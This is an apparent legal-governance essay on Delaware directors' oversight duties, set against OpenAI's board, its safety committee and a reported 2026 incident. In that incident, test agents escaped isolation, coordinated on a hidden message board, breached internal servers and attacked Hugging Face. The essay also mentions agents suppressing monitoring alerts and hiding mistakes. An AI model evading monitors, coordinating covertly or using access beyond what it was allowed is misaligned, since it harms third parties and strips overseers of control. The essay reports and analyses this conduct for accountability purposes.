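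Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm defended Boeing and the directors, welcomed the ruling. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, they argue that reports on a risk that managers are already addressing may show that oversight is working. They are right that such reports are not evidence of bad faith, but two years without improvement suggests that the oversight was not working very well.

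The stockholders also accused the directors of setting production targets that Boeing could not meet lawfully. This charge is more serious than poor oversight because it means directors knowingly caused the company to break the law. In 2011 the Court of Chancery found a charge of this kind plausible against the leaders of Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine-safety laws to save money. Zurn saw nothing comparable at Boeing, which had repeatedly delayed increases in production.

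Meta's directors faced a similar claim over Facebook users' privacy. The trial began in July 2025, but the parties settled for $190 million on the second day, and the court made no finding of liability. The same month, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of the drug company Corcept Therapeutics. According to Zurn's summary of that ruling, the complaint did not describe red flags that should have alerted the directors to an illegal scheme.

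### Does the law reward form over substance?

These decisions suggest that directors can protect themselves by setting up committees and receiving reports, even if the reports are useless. GM's directors won partly because they had a risk report, although it rated a deadly category of risk as acceptable. A quarterly safety report to Boeing's board, even one that left out MCAS, might have defeated the stockholders' main claim.

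Courts are so lenient partly because they are judging whether directors acted in bad faith, and a director who set up a weak system may have sincerely tried. Judges also see these cases only after a disaster, when it is easy to pick out the one report that mattered. And if directors could be made to pay whenever a system failed, cautious people might refuse to join the boards of companies with dangerous products.

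A committee that does little may not be enough, either. In *Hu*, a 2020 case, the audit committee of a China-based company met once a year, for a matter of minutes, although it knew of serious weaknesses in the company's accounting controls. The court allowed the suit to proceed, according to Weinstein and colleagues.

A working reporting system also makes it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a problem, because they have to respond to any clear warning they receive. The 2026 Boeing ruling shows that this response can be modest. The duty of oversight therefore gives boards a strong reason to create a reporting channel, but a much weaker reason to make sure it works.

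### Officers who keep facts from the board

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery ruled that officers also owe a duty of oversight. Stockholders of McDonald's alleged that David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers are generally responsible for monitoring their own areas and must report serious warnings to their superiors or the board. That March he dismissed the claim against the directors, who had responded to the problem.

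Laster's ruling could matter most when information doesn't reach the board. Carrie Tolstedt, who headed Wells Fargo's Community Bank, was in a much better position than any director to reveal how many employees the bank had dismissed.

But stockholders will often find the ruling hard to use. A claim against an officer also belongs to the company, so the directors decide whether to bring it unless they can't be impartial. The claims against officers in both Boeing suits failed for this reason. Directors who learn that an officer misled them can have the company sue, but they may prefer to let the officer leave quietly rather than go through a trial that reveals how little they knew.

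### Access to company documents

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets stockholders investigate suspected wrongdoing through a books-and-records request, a legal demand to inspect documents such as board minutes. These requests are especially useful in oversight cases, because stockholders must describe specific failures before the court lets them gather evidence in the ordinary way. Weinstein and colleagues attribute the recent success of oversight claims to stockholders making these requests more often and to judges' willingness to grant broad access.

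Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025, when the governor signed Senate Bill 21. Some large companies had moved their incorporation to other states or were considering it, and legislators wanted to stop more from leaving. Stockholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity". They can ordinarily obtain only certain formal records, which include board and committee minutes, material that directors received in connection with board decisions, recent annual financial statements, and directors' independence questionnaires, but not emails.

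If a company lacks minutes or certain other formal records, a court can order it to produce substitutes, so a board gains little by not keeping formal records. To get other records, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the specific records are essential.

The new limits should matter least when a board has no reporting channel, because stockholders can still read the committee charters and minutes and point out that safety never appears in them. Marchand could probably have made much of his case against Blue Bell's directors from these documents.

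Stockholders will find it harder to show that directors ignored a warning or knew they were failing in their duty. Board papers may reveal what managers told the directors, but Zurn also relied on Collins's email to Calhoun, which a stockholder could not ordinarily obtain under the new rules.

The limits make it hardest to find facts that never reached the board, because the evidence is usually in employees' messages and internal complaints. Boeing's stockholders could have learned some of those facts from the company's agreement with the Justice Department and from the congressional investigation. If no regulator or journalist has investigated a company, its stockholders may have no way to learn such facts without those internal records.

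## What OpenAI's overseers were told, from 2023 to 2026

Boeing's stockholders could quote board agendas and directors' emails to show what the board had heard about the 737 MAX. Far less is public about OpenAI. The main evidence is trial testimony, the company's own account of one serious accident, leaked emails, and statements by former directors and employees who have their own conduct to defend. This evidence shows in fair detail what OpenAI's staff knew before the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but very little of what the directors knew.

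### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. One of them, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These are mostly claims of false reports, though the board could also have missed the ChatGPT launch because no rule required managers to report it. Altman returned within five days. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of its conclusions in March 2024. The firm blamed a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.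 This does not directly contradict Toner, because a chief executive can mislead his board without making his dismissal necessary. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale rejected her claims or considered them too minor to require his removal.

Most of Theranos's directors lacked the knowledge to judge a blood analyser, whereas OpenAI's board in 2023 included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Toner, a researcher in AI policy. If Toner is right, their expertise was little help. The directors also could not keep Altman out after dismissing him. Unlike Holmes, he had no stockholder votes to use against them, because a nonprofit has no stockholders. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him soon left the board. They had published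 no evidence for their accusation, which gave employees little reason to take their side. To remove a popular chief executive, a board needs evidence it can show to others as well as the legal power to act.

### The committee's record

When the computer scientist Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in August 2024, its members included Altman, four other directors and some of the company's technical experts (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions until he left the committee the following month.

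Kolter, who now chairs the committee, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 his team found automated ways to get around the safeguards of large language models, so he knows from his own research how they fail. But his time is limited. When he joined the board, he also held posts at Bosch and at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup.

Kolter testified about the committee in *Musk v. Altman*, the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He described its two formal requests for a delay and, according to Not For Private Gain, said it had met no pushback when it used its authority. Nothing comparable is on record for the boards of Boeing or GM in the years before their products killed people. His testimony is some evidence that the committee does not simply ignore warnings that reach it.

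The testimony would be more useful with details. Not For Private Gain noted that the public does not know when or why the committee made its requests. Managers might accept three more days to finish a test but object to a three-month delay that let a competitor get ahead. Without knowing how much the delays hurt OpenAI, outsiders cannot tell whether managers respected the committee's authority or just didn't mind its requests.

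Kolter was also talking about models that OpenAI wanted to release. A model that OpenAI builds only for its own research may never reach the committee for a final review, although the committee's responsibilities cover development as well as release.

The doubts about the committee's staff are harder to assess. Not For Private Gain found no sign of staff dedicated to oversight. It also noted that the OpenAI Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but had no chief executive. OpenAI Group has agreed to supply the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, so the committee may be getting help from the company's employees. That would save the committee's part-time members some work, but leave them dependent on the organisation they oversee.

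The OpenAI staff who might have prepared reports for the committee were also changing. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that the company dissolved over roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. Campaigners wrote the page, and OpenAI may have given the teams' work to other employees. But after a reorganisation, staff can easily lose track of who is responsible for telling the directors what.

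OpenAI's written account of who oversaw safety was out of date too. As of September 2026, the company had last revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it assesses models for dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework therefore omitted basic facts about the restructured company, including the committee's power to stop a release.

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack and too late to have questioned anyone before it happened. The agreement with California's attorney general required a second director who did not also sit on the Group's board, and *OpenAI Report Card* calculates that Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners thought the appointment looked more like public relations than good governance. They may be right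 about the timing, but Christiano can still review incident reports even if he was appointed for publicity.

### What staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, AI systems that work on a task for long periods without supervision, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some of the agents escaped this isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

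OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The dates below come from these two reports and OpenAI's first public statement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, on public evidence |
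|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first note on what became an unauthorised message board | Nobody at OpenAI |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team, which also saw an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | Responders, who traced it to a hacking test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
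| 4–5 July | Agents' activity put an internal server out of service | Responders, who found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control |
| 6 July | OpenAI reported a security flaw to the maker of the server's software | The software company, JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | The staff running the tests; who approved the restart is not public |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but apparently nobody at OpenAI |
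| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected | The public, though not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect the attack to its agents | OpenAI's responders and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public and, by this date at the latest, the Safety and Security Committee |

By late May, more than six weeks before the attack, staff had noticed two of the most important facts, that the agents were communicating with one another and that some had reached the internet. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July server incident did not realise that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. It is not publicly known whether the staff had tried to tell them.

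Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the responders who investigated on 27 June also found that agents were using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. Eight days later, the leaders of incident response apparently still did not know. The information therefore did not get from the on-call staff to their own superiors, long before anyone had to decide whether to tell a director.

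OpenAI's responders seem to have seen a security problem with a server and missed the more serious problem, that agents were deliberately evading their restrictions. GM's engineers had made a similar mistake when they decided that the Cobalt's stalling was not a safety issue. The responders had some excuse, because OpenAI had told agents in the test to hack software, so an alert about hacking might have looked like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI wrote afterwards that agents' behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

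On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and by the next day it had reported the flaw to JFrog. JFrog, an outside software company, learned of part of the problem within a day of the discovery. No public document shows whether OpenAI told its own safety committee as quickly.

OpenAI then resumed the tests, and within days agents had set up another message board. METR found that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them later took part in the attack. A longer pause might have prevented this, but only if OpenAI had used it to find out what the agents had been doing, because repairing the server alone would only have delayed the next attempt.

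OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it ended. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation that led back to Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contained the break-in and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters report cited in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. OpenAI's executives could not have warned the committee during the attack because they did not know about it.

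### How far the chronology can be trusted

Almost everything public about who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and read more than a thousand agents' transcripts, but OpenAI limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July. Their scope excluded the May incidents and OpenAI's own investigation of the attack. As a result, they learned little about the people supervising the agents, though they learned a great deal about the agents themselves.

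OpenAI could also redact confidential information from METR's report. METR said that, apart from omissions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators stood by their findings, but admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

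OpenAI's account is still fairly credible where it embarrasses the company. Few companies would invent a team that saw the warning signs in May, or on-call staff who let the test continue. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", which the Bloomberg reporters Metz and Stone made the main point of their story. It added that it was still reviewing the process that led to those decisions. The account is less reliable as a complete record, because OpenAI wrote it and may have left out details such as who approved the restart and what executives had heard by then.

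### What the committee had heard

The committee first appears in the public record of the incident on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". If the statement was accurate, the committee knew about the attack within about a day after OpenAI discovered its own role. At Boeing, Muilenburg waited a week after the Lion Air crash to write to the directors.

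No earlier date is public. After OpenAI published its technical report, Not For Private Gain asked the company how it had kept the committee informed of the earlier incidents and what the committee had done in response. OpenAI wrote only that teams working on the response "reported regularly throughout the incident response to executive leadership", and separately that the committee oversees its safety practices. Even if the executives passed everything on at once, the directors would have been relying on them for most of what they learned.

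The committee is very unlikely to have understood the significance of the message board before the attack, since the leaders of incident response did not. By OpenAI's own account, the facts stopped far below the board of directors.

The break-in of 5 July is harder to classify because the leaders of incident response did know about it. If they told the committee, the directors had a warning before the attack, though a weak one, since managers believed they had repaired the damage. If they did not, perhaps no rule required them to report a break-in on the company's own systems, which would be a missing reporting channel, or perhaps a rule existed and someone decided this incident was not serious enough to report. The unpublished documents that set out the committee's authority might show which explanation is right.

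Regular meetings might not have helped. The attack began only 14 days after the alert of 27 June and six days after the server incident, whereas Boeing's directors had 132 days between the two crashes. A committee that met every month could have had no meeting in either of OpenAI's periods, in which case it could have learned of the danger in time only if someone had contacted its members between meetings.

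A review before release would not have helped either, because a research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. Only a few employees used that model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold in a more restricted form, played a smaller part. The committee could have asked how OpenAI tested its research models, but reviewing only proposed releases would not have led a director to ask about this one.

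The public learned in stages what had happened, and it is not clear whether the directors did too. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. On 5 August two of its researchers told a security conference that a model had first exploited a flaw in the company's internal systems on 26 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The report of 26 August added that on-call staff had examined the agents' activity and decided on 27 June to let it continue. If the committee learned these facts no faster than the public, it oversaw the first five weeks of the review without knowing about that decision. Investigations by the California attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission may eventually establish when the directors learned these facts.

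### Emails to executives

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. Both employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times, whose reporters had seen the emails, disclosed them on 29 September 2026 in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

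The complaint seems to have been justified. OpenAI has acknowledged that its usual monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, did not run on the tests that led to the attack. It also said its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The two employees had identified this kind of weakness, though nobody has shown that they were worried about these particular tests.

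OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said it had slowed some AI development. It is not publicly known whether any of these channels leads to the committee. A channel that ends with the executives who set the testing schedule would not have helped these employees, because those executives may already have read the employees' emails.

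On the evidence so far, this was another case in which the facts did not reach the board, like the 2018 letter about schedule pressure from Boeing's test department. But Altman is a director as well as the chief executive, and the newspaper did not name the executives who received the emails. If he was one of them, a director had the warning and did not heed it. Employees, however, described him as not closely involved in security, and attributed many of the daily decisions to Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer. It is also unclear what executives later told the committee. If they had read the emails and then assured it that monitoring was adequate, they gave it a false report, but there is no public evidence that they did so.

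On the day the story appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a harsher conclusion in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). He called for OpenAI to replace its management and argued that the board should be liable if it did nothing. Nobody has shown that the directors received the emails, so the emails do not show that the directors were at fault before the attack. But since 29 September, every director has been able to read about the emails in a newspaper, which puts them in much the same position as Theranos's directors in October 2015 and Boeing's in November 2018.

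Other evidence besides the emails suggests a wider problem. The New York Times counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked or tried to hack organisations, or behaved in other unauthorised ways such as hiding mistakes. Independent security researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had initially disregarded their reports of serious flaws, but Pusateri said it had acted immediately. Not For Private Gain quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Other companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, have disclosed similar incidents, so not all of this is unique to OpenAI. Even so, if a committee had asked for a list of agents' escapes from testing in the first half of 2026, it might have seen the pattern before Hugging Face did.

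### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the petition popularised Wang's term "pacing".

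On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that deal with safety at OpenAI. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside it and to publish clear rules on how employees may deal with those assessors. They also urged it not to adopt techniques that make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

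The three gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on social media (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked secrets, and denied leaking any. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She also said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

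OpenAI denies that it punished them for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

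Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is right. A company whose models could be dangerous in the wrong hands has good reason to enforce rules on confidential information, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees. But OpenAI has published no evidence of the violations. The researchers wrote that the rules for dealing with METR were still being developed during the investigation. If so, Korbak could have broken one without knowing it. He and his colleagues also had an interest in describing their conduct favourably.

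Their fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR has not come true, since OpenAI named METR in November as one of four outside assessors. But their warning about colleagues becoming afraid to speak does not depend on the reason for the dismissals. A researcher who sees three colleagues lose their jobs without a specific public explanation may decide that it is safer not to call an outside expert or put a concern in writing. The board is then less likely to learn what she knows, as happened at Wells Fargo when Tolstedt's subordinates were afraid to disagree with her.

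Korbak and colleagues also wrote in the letter that Balesni had discussed his work on monitoring with board members as well as senior executives. They did not name the directors. So at least one safety researcher could talk to directors directly. Such informal contact is valuable because directors can ask follow-up questions, but it depends heavily on personal relationships, and Balesni no longer works at OpenAI.

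The replies that KJZZ and Forlini reported came from OpenAI, not from the committee. Unlike most of what the committee receives, the letter came from people no longer under management's control. It contained a claim that managers would have difficulty checking, because employees who fear dismissal are unlikely to tell their own managers. Kolter or Christiano could interview some employees privately, using the Foundation's right of access to them.

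## Whether the duty of oversight reaches OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's directors almost certainly owe the duty of oversight, but a lawsuit claiming they breached it over the Hugging Face attack would probably fail on the evidence now public. OpenAI has a safety committee, and no public evidence shows that the committee's members knew before the attack that agents were escaping from tests.

A court would have little precedent to follow. As Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, pointed out in May, no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. No such ruling appears to have followed by late November, nor any stockholder suit against OpenAI's directors over the attack. Anyone who brought one would have to argue that:

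1. OpenAI's directors owe the Delaware duty of oversight.
2. AI safety is a mission-critical risk for OpenAI, so the directors must monitor it themselves.
3. The directors had no system for reporting on it, or they ignored red flags.
4. They acted in bad faith, knowing that they were neglecting their duty.
5. The person suing has standing, meaning a legal right to bring the case.

### Who owes the duty, and to whom

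OpenAI Group is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its directors still owe the ordinary duties of corporate directors. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court judged the directors of a charitable corporation by the standards it applies to business directors, and added that they have a special duty to advance the charity's goals.

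The Foundation's directors have more grounds to argue that the duty does not apply to them. Courts developed the duty of oversight in suits by stockholders of businesses and have rarely had to apply it to charities. The directors could also argue that the Foundation owns shares in the business but does not run it. That argument is difficult to make about safety, however, because OpenAI's agreement with California gives the Foundation's committee oversight of the whole enterprise.

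Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano probably know more about AI safety than anyone else on the committee, but they attend the Group's board only as observers, who generally do not owe a director's duties. The Group's stockholders therefore probably could not sue either of them for poor oversight. Directors who sit on both boards, by contrast, owe duties to both organisations.

### Is AI safety mission-critical for OpenAI?

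OpenAI would find it awkward to deny this. Its stated mission is about how powerful AI affects humanity, and it agreed to keep a board safety committee as a condition of its restructuring. It has also warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026.

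The directors could reply that an escape during testing is different from contaminated ice cream. Blue Bell had to stop selling its only product, and Boeing could not deliver its most important aircraft, but OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT after the attack. A research model had carried out most of the attack, and a director might say that containing such a model is a problem of laboratory security, which managers can handle.

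That reply is weak, because OpenAI builds its products from its research and sells agents to customers who need to trust them. A court would probably accept that controlling the agents is central to OpenAI's business. The directors have better defences on the other points.

### The committee makes a claim of "no system" difficult

OpenAI's board has a committee devoted to safety, whereas none of the charters of Boeing's five board committees mentioned aircraft safety. Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI's committee has used its powers. General Motors' directors won their case with a much less specialised oversight system than OpenAI's.

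Because the Hugging Face attack came from a test, a stockholder could argue more narrowly that a committee reviewing proposed releases was not a system for monitoring tests. In 2021, Vice Chancellor Zurn did not accept that Boeing's Audit Committee, which dealt with risk in general, was a system for monitoring aircraft safety. But the written responsibilities of OpenAI's committee include development. If it never asked about tests, a court would probably call that a flaw in OpenAI's system, which would not prove bad faith.

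One could also argue that the Group's board has left the safety of its own business to another organisation's committee, because the committee belongs to the Foundation. This might worry a judge if the two boards were unconnected, but they have mostly the same members, and the Group had to sign a contract giving the committee its powers. Relying on that arrangement looks much more like an attempt to oversee safety than a refusal to try.

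This assessment could change if the minutes showed that the committee hardly ever met or never asked for reports, but Kolter's testimony makes that unlikely.

### Which warnings could count as red flags?

A stockholder would probably do better to argue that the directors ignored a warning. Under Zurn's 2026 Boeing ruling, the warning would have to be grave, known to the directors, and closely related to the harm that followed.

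| Possible warning | Did the directors have it? | Main difficulty for a stockholder |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter, September 2025 | Yes | It was about chatbots harming users, not agents escaping |
| Employees' emails about weak monitoring, months before the attack | Unknown | Executives received them, and no director is known to have done so |
| Break-in on OpenAI's own server, early July 2026 | Unknown | Managers believed they had repaired the damage |
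| Hugging Face attack, disclosed 21 July 2026 | Yes | OpenAI responded with a review that the committee oversaw |
| Reports of other incidents and the dismissed researchers' letter, September and October 2026 | Almost certainly | A stockholder would need to show that further harm followed |

The clearest example of a warning that reached the board is the letter that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, sent the directors in September 2025 while reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that the letter linked chatbots' inappropriate interactions with children to recent suicides. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, replied publicly that OpenAI was "fully committed" to addressing the concerns, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

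The letter would be of little use in a suit about Hugging Face, because its warning was about vulnerable teenagers, not agents that may break into another company. It could matter much more in a suit about ChatGPT. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm the chatbot allegedly did to children and adults. If that harm continued after September 2025, the directors could not say that nobody had warned them. They could still point to a response, since OpenAI had announced parental controls two days before the letter, and Delaware courts do not require a response to succeed.

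The directors' legal position on escaping agents changed once they knew of the attack. They had further reason for concern in early October, when OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents cause a second serious accident in a similar way, stockholders will have much better evidence that the directors knew of the danger.

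Even then the suit would depend on what the directors had done in the meantime. OpenAI has published technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and adopted a framework for disclosing incidents. Boeing's directors won dismissal in 2026 partly because they had kept working on known problems, including one that was not improving.

### What the mission-only rule adds

On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only the mission. This rule could help a stockholder prove bad faith, and it covers everything the committee's members do or decide in that role.

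Suppose the directors learn that agents have escaped from a test, and that a six-week pause would delay a product worth $1 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary company can weigh the lost sales against the danger, and courts rarely second-guess the result. OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider the lost sales. If the minutes showed that they had continued the test to protect sales, a stockholder could accuse them of knowingly breaking a rule, which is much more serious than making a bad decision. They could hardly claim ignorance of the rule, because the attorneys general require directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training on their duties.

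But the rule limits the reasons directors may have for a decision and does not cover how they find out that a decision is needed. A director who had never heard of the agents' message board would not have broken the rule, because they could not have weighed it against sales.

The mission can also justify moving quickly. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI has described broad release as one of the better ways to make AI safe. A director who sincerely believes this can approve a fast release without thinking about stockholders' profits. A stockholder would probably need emails to prove the belief was insincere, and Delaware's 2025 amendments made emails much harder to obtain before suing.

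### Does the 2% threshold apply?

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation normally have to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. To sue them for failing to do so, stockholders must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough where that is less than 2%.

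When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so 2% of the company was worth about $10 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation could easily meet the threshold, but a typical employee could not. Such a suit would also rarely lead to damages. Under the same law, a director with no conflict of interest does not act in bad faith merely by balancing competing interests badly, unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

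An oversight claim should not have to meet the ownership threshold, which applies only to suits that enforce the balancing requirement. The duty of oversight binds directors of every Delaware corporation, so a stockholder with a single share could sue over a breach.

It would be less clear whether the threshold applied if a stockholder relied heavily on the mission-only rule. The directors might argue that it did because the suit was really about balancing. The stockholder could answer that the rule forbids balancing on safety issues, so a suit based on it cannot be one to enforce balancing. That answer seems right, but it appears to be untested. A careful stockholder would use the rule only as evidence of what the directors knew they had to do.

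### Business risk or breach of law?

The SolarWinds directors won partly because no identified law specified how the company had to protect itself from hackers. The 2026 Boeing ruling also distinguished business risks from clear legal obligations, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it much harder for OpenAI's directors to argue that no statute governs how the company tests its models. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover risks from models that a developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and a violation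 can cost up to $1 million.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models against attack and report serious incidents. A director who knew that OpenAI was breaking either law and did nothing could not defend the inaction as a business judgement.

It is far less clear that the Hugging Face attack involved such a breach. Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a loss of control qualifies on its own only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also qualify, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU law largely exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market, so it might cover GPT-5.6 Sol's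 part in the attack but not the research model's larger part.

A more promising argument is that OpenAI did not follow its own published rules. The California Department of Justice alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If those policies were part of the framework that SB 53 requires, breaking them could violate the statute. A stockholder would still have to show that the directors knew about this, not just the staff running the tests.

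Another part of SB 53 could help with that. It requires developers to give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report certain dangers and violations internally, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused in a report does not receive it. If an OpenAI employee reported escaping agents through this channel in early 2026, the directors should have received the warning, possibly before July. Nobody has said publicly whether any employee made such a report.

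*OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI has asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls. Clearer legal duties would make it harder for directors of any AI company to call a safety failure a business risk.

Stockholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, have already brought a claim based on breaches of law. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a derivative suit, filed in a California federal court in November 2026, over the alleged training of AI on creative works, images and voiceprints without permission. The stockholders argue that the directors ignored a "tidal wave" of lawsuits over this training. The directors almost certainly knew about those lawsuits, but being sued does not prove that a company has broken the law.

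### Who could sue over OpenAI Group?

Any stockholder of OpenAI Group could bring a derivative suit if they owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong and kept them throughout the case. People who first buy shares in a future public offering could not sue over what happened in July 2026.

The largest stockholders are unlikely to sue. Microsoft has a valuable commercial relationship with OpenAI. The Foundation could sue as a stockholder, but nine of its eleven directors would be voting on whether to sue a board on which they sit. Current and former employees who own shares are more plausible plaintiffs, and some may know which records to ask for.

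A stockholder would then have to show that at least half of the Group's directors could not decide impartially whether the company should sue. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI, and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owns part of Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The campaigners regard such ties as self-dealing. These ties might help a stockholder argue that the two directors depend on Sam Altman's goodwill, but they do not show that either man ignored a safety warning. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined the boards only in July 2026, so they have little reason to fear liability for what happened earlier.

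The suit would also have to identify a loss to OpenAI Group itself. Hugging Face and the other organisations that agents attacked have their own claims. Boeing's stockholders could point to billions of dollars in costs from the crashes. Nobody has shown that the attack caused OpenAI losses on that scale, though its costs could become large if it loses in court or has to stop important work for a long time.

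### Who could sue the Foundation's directors?

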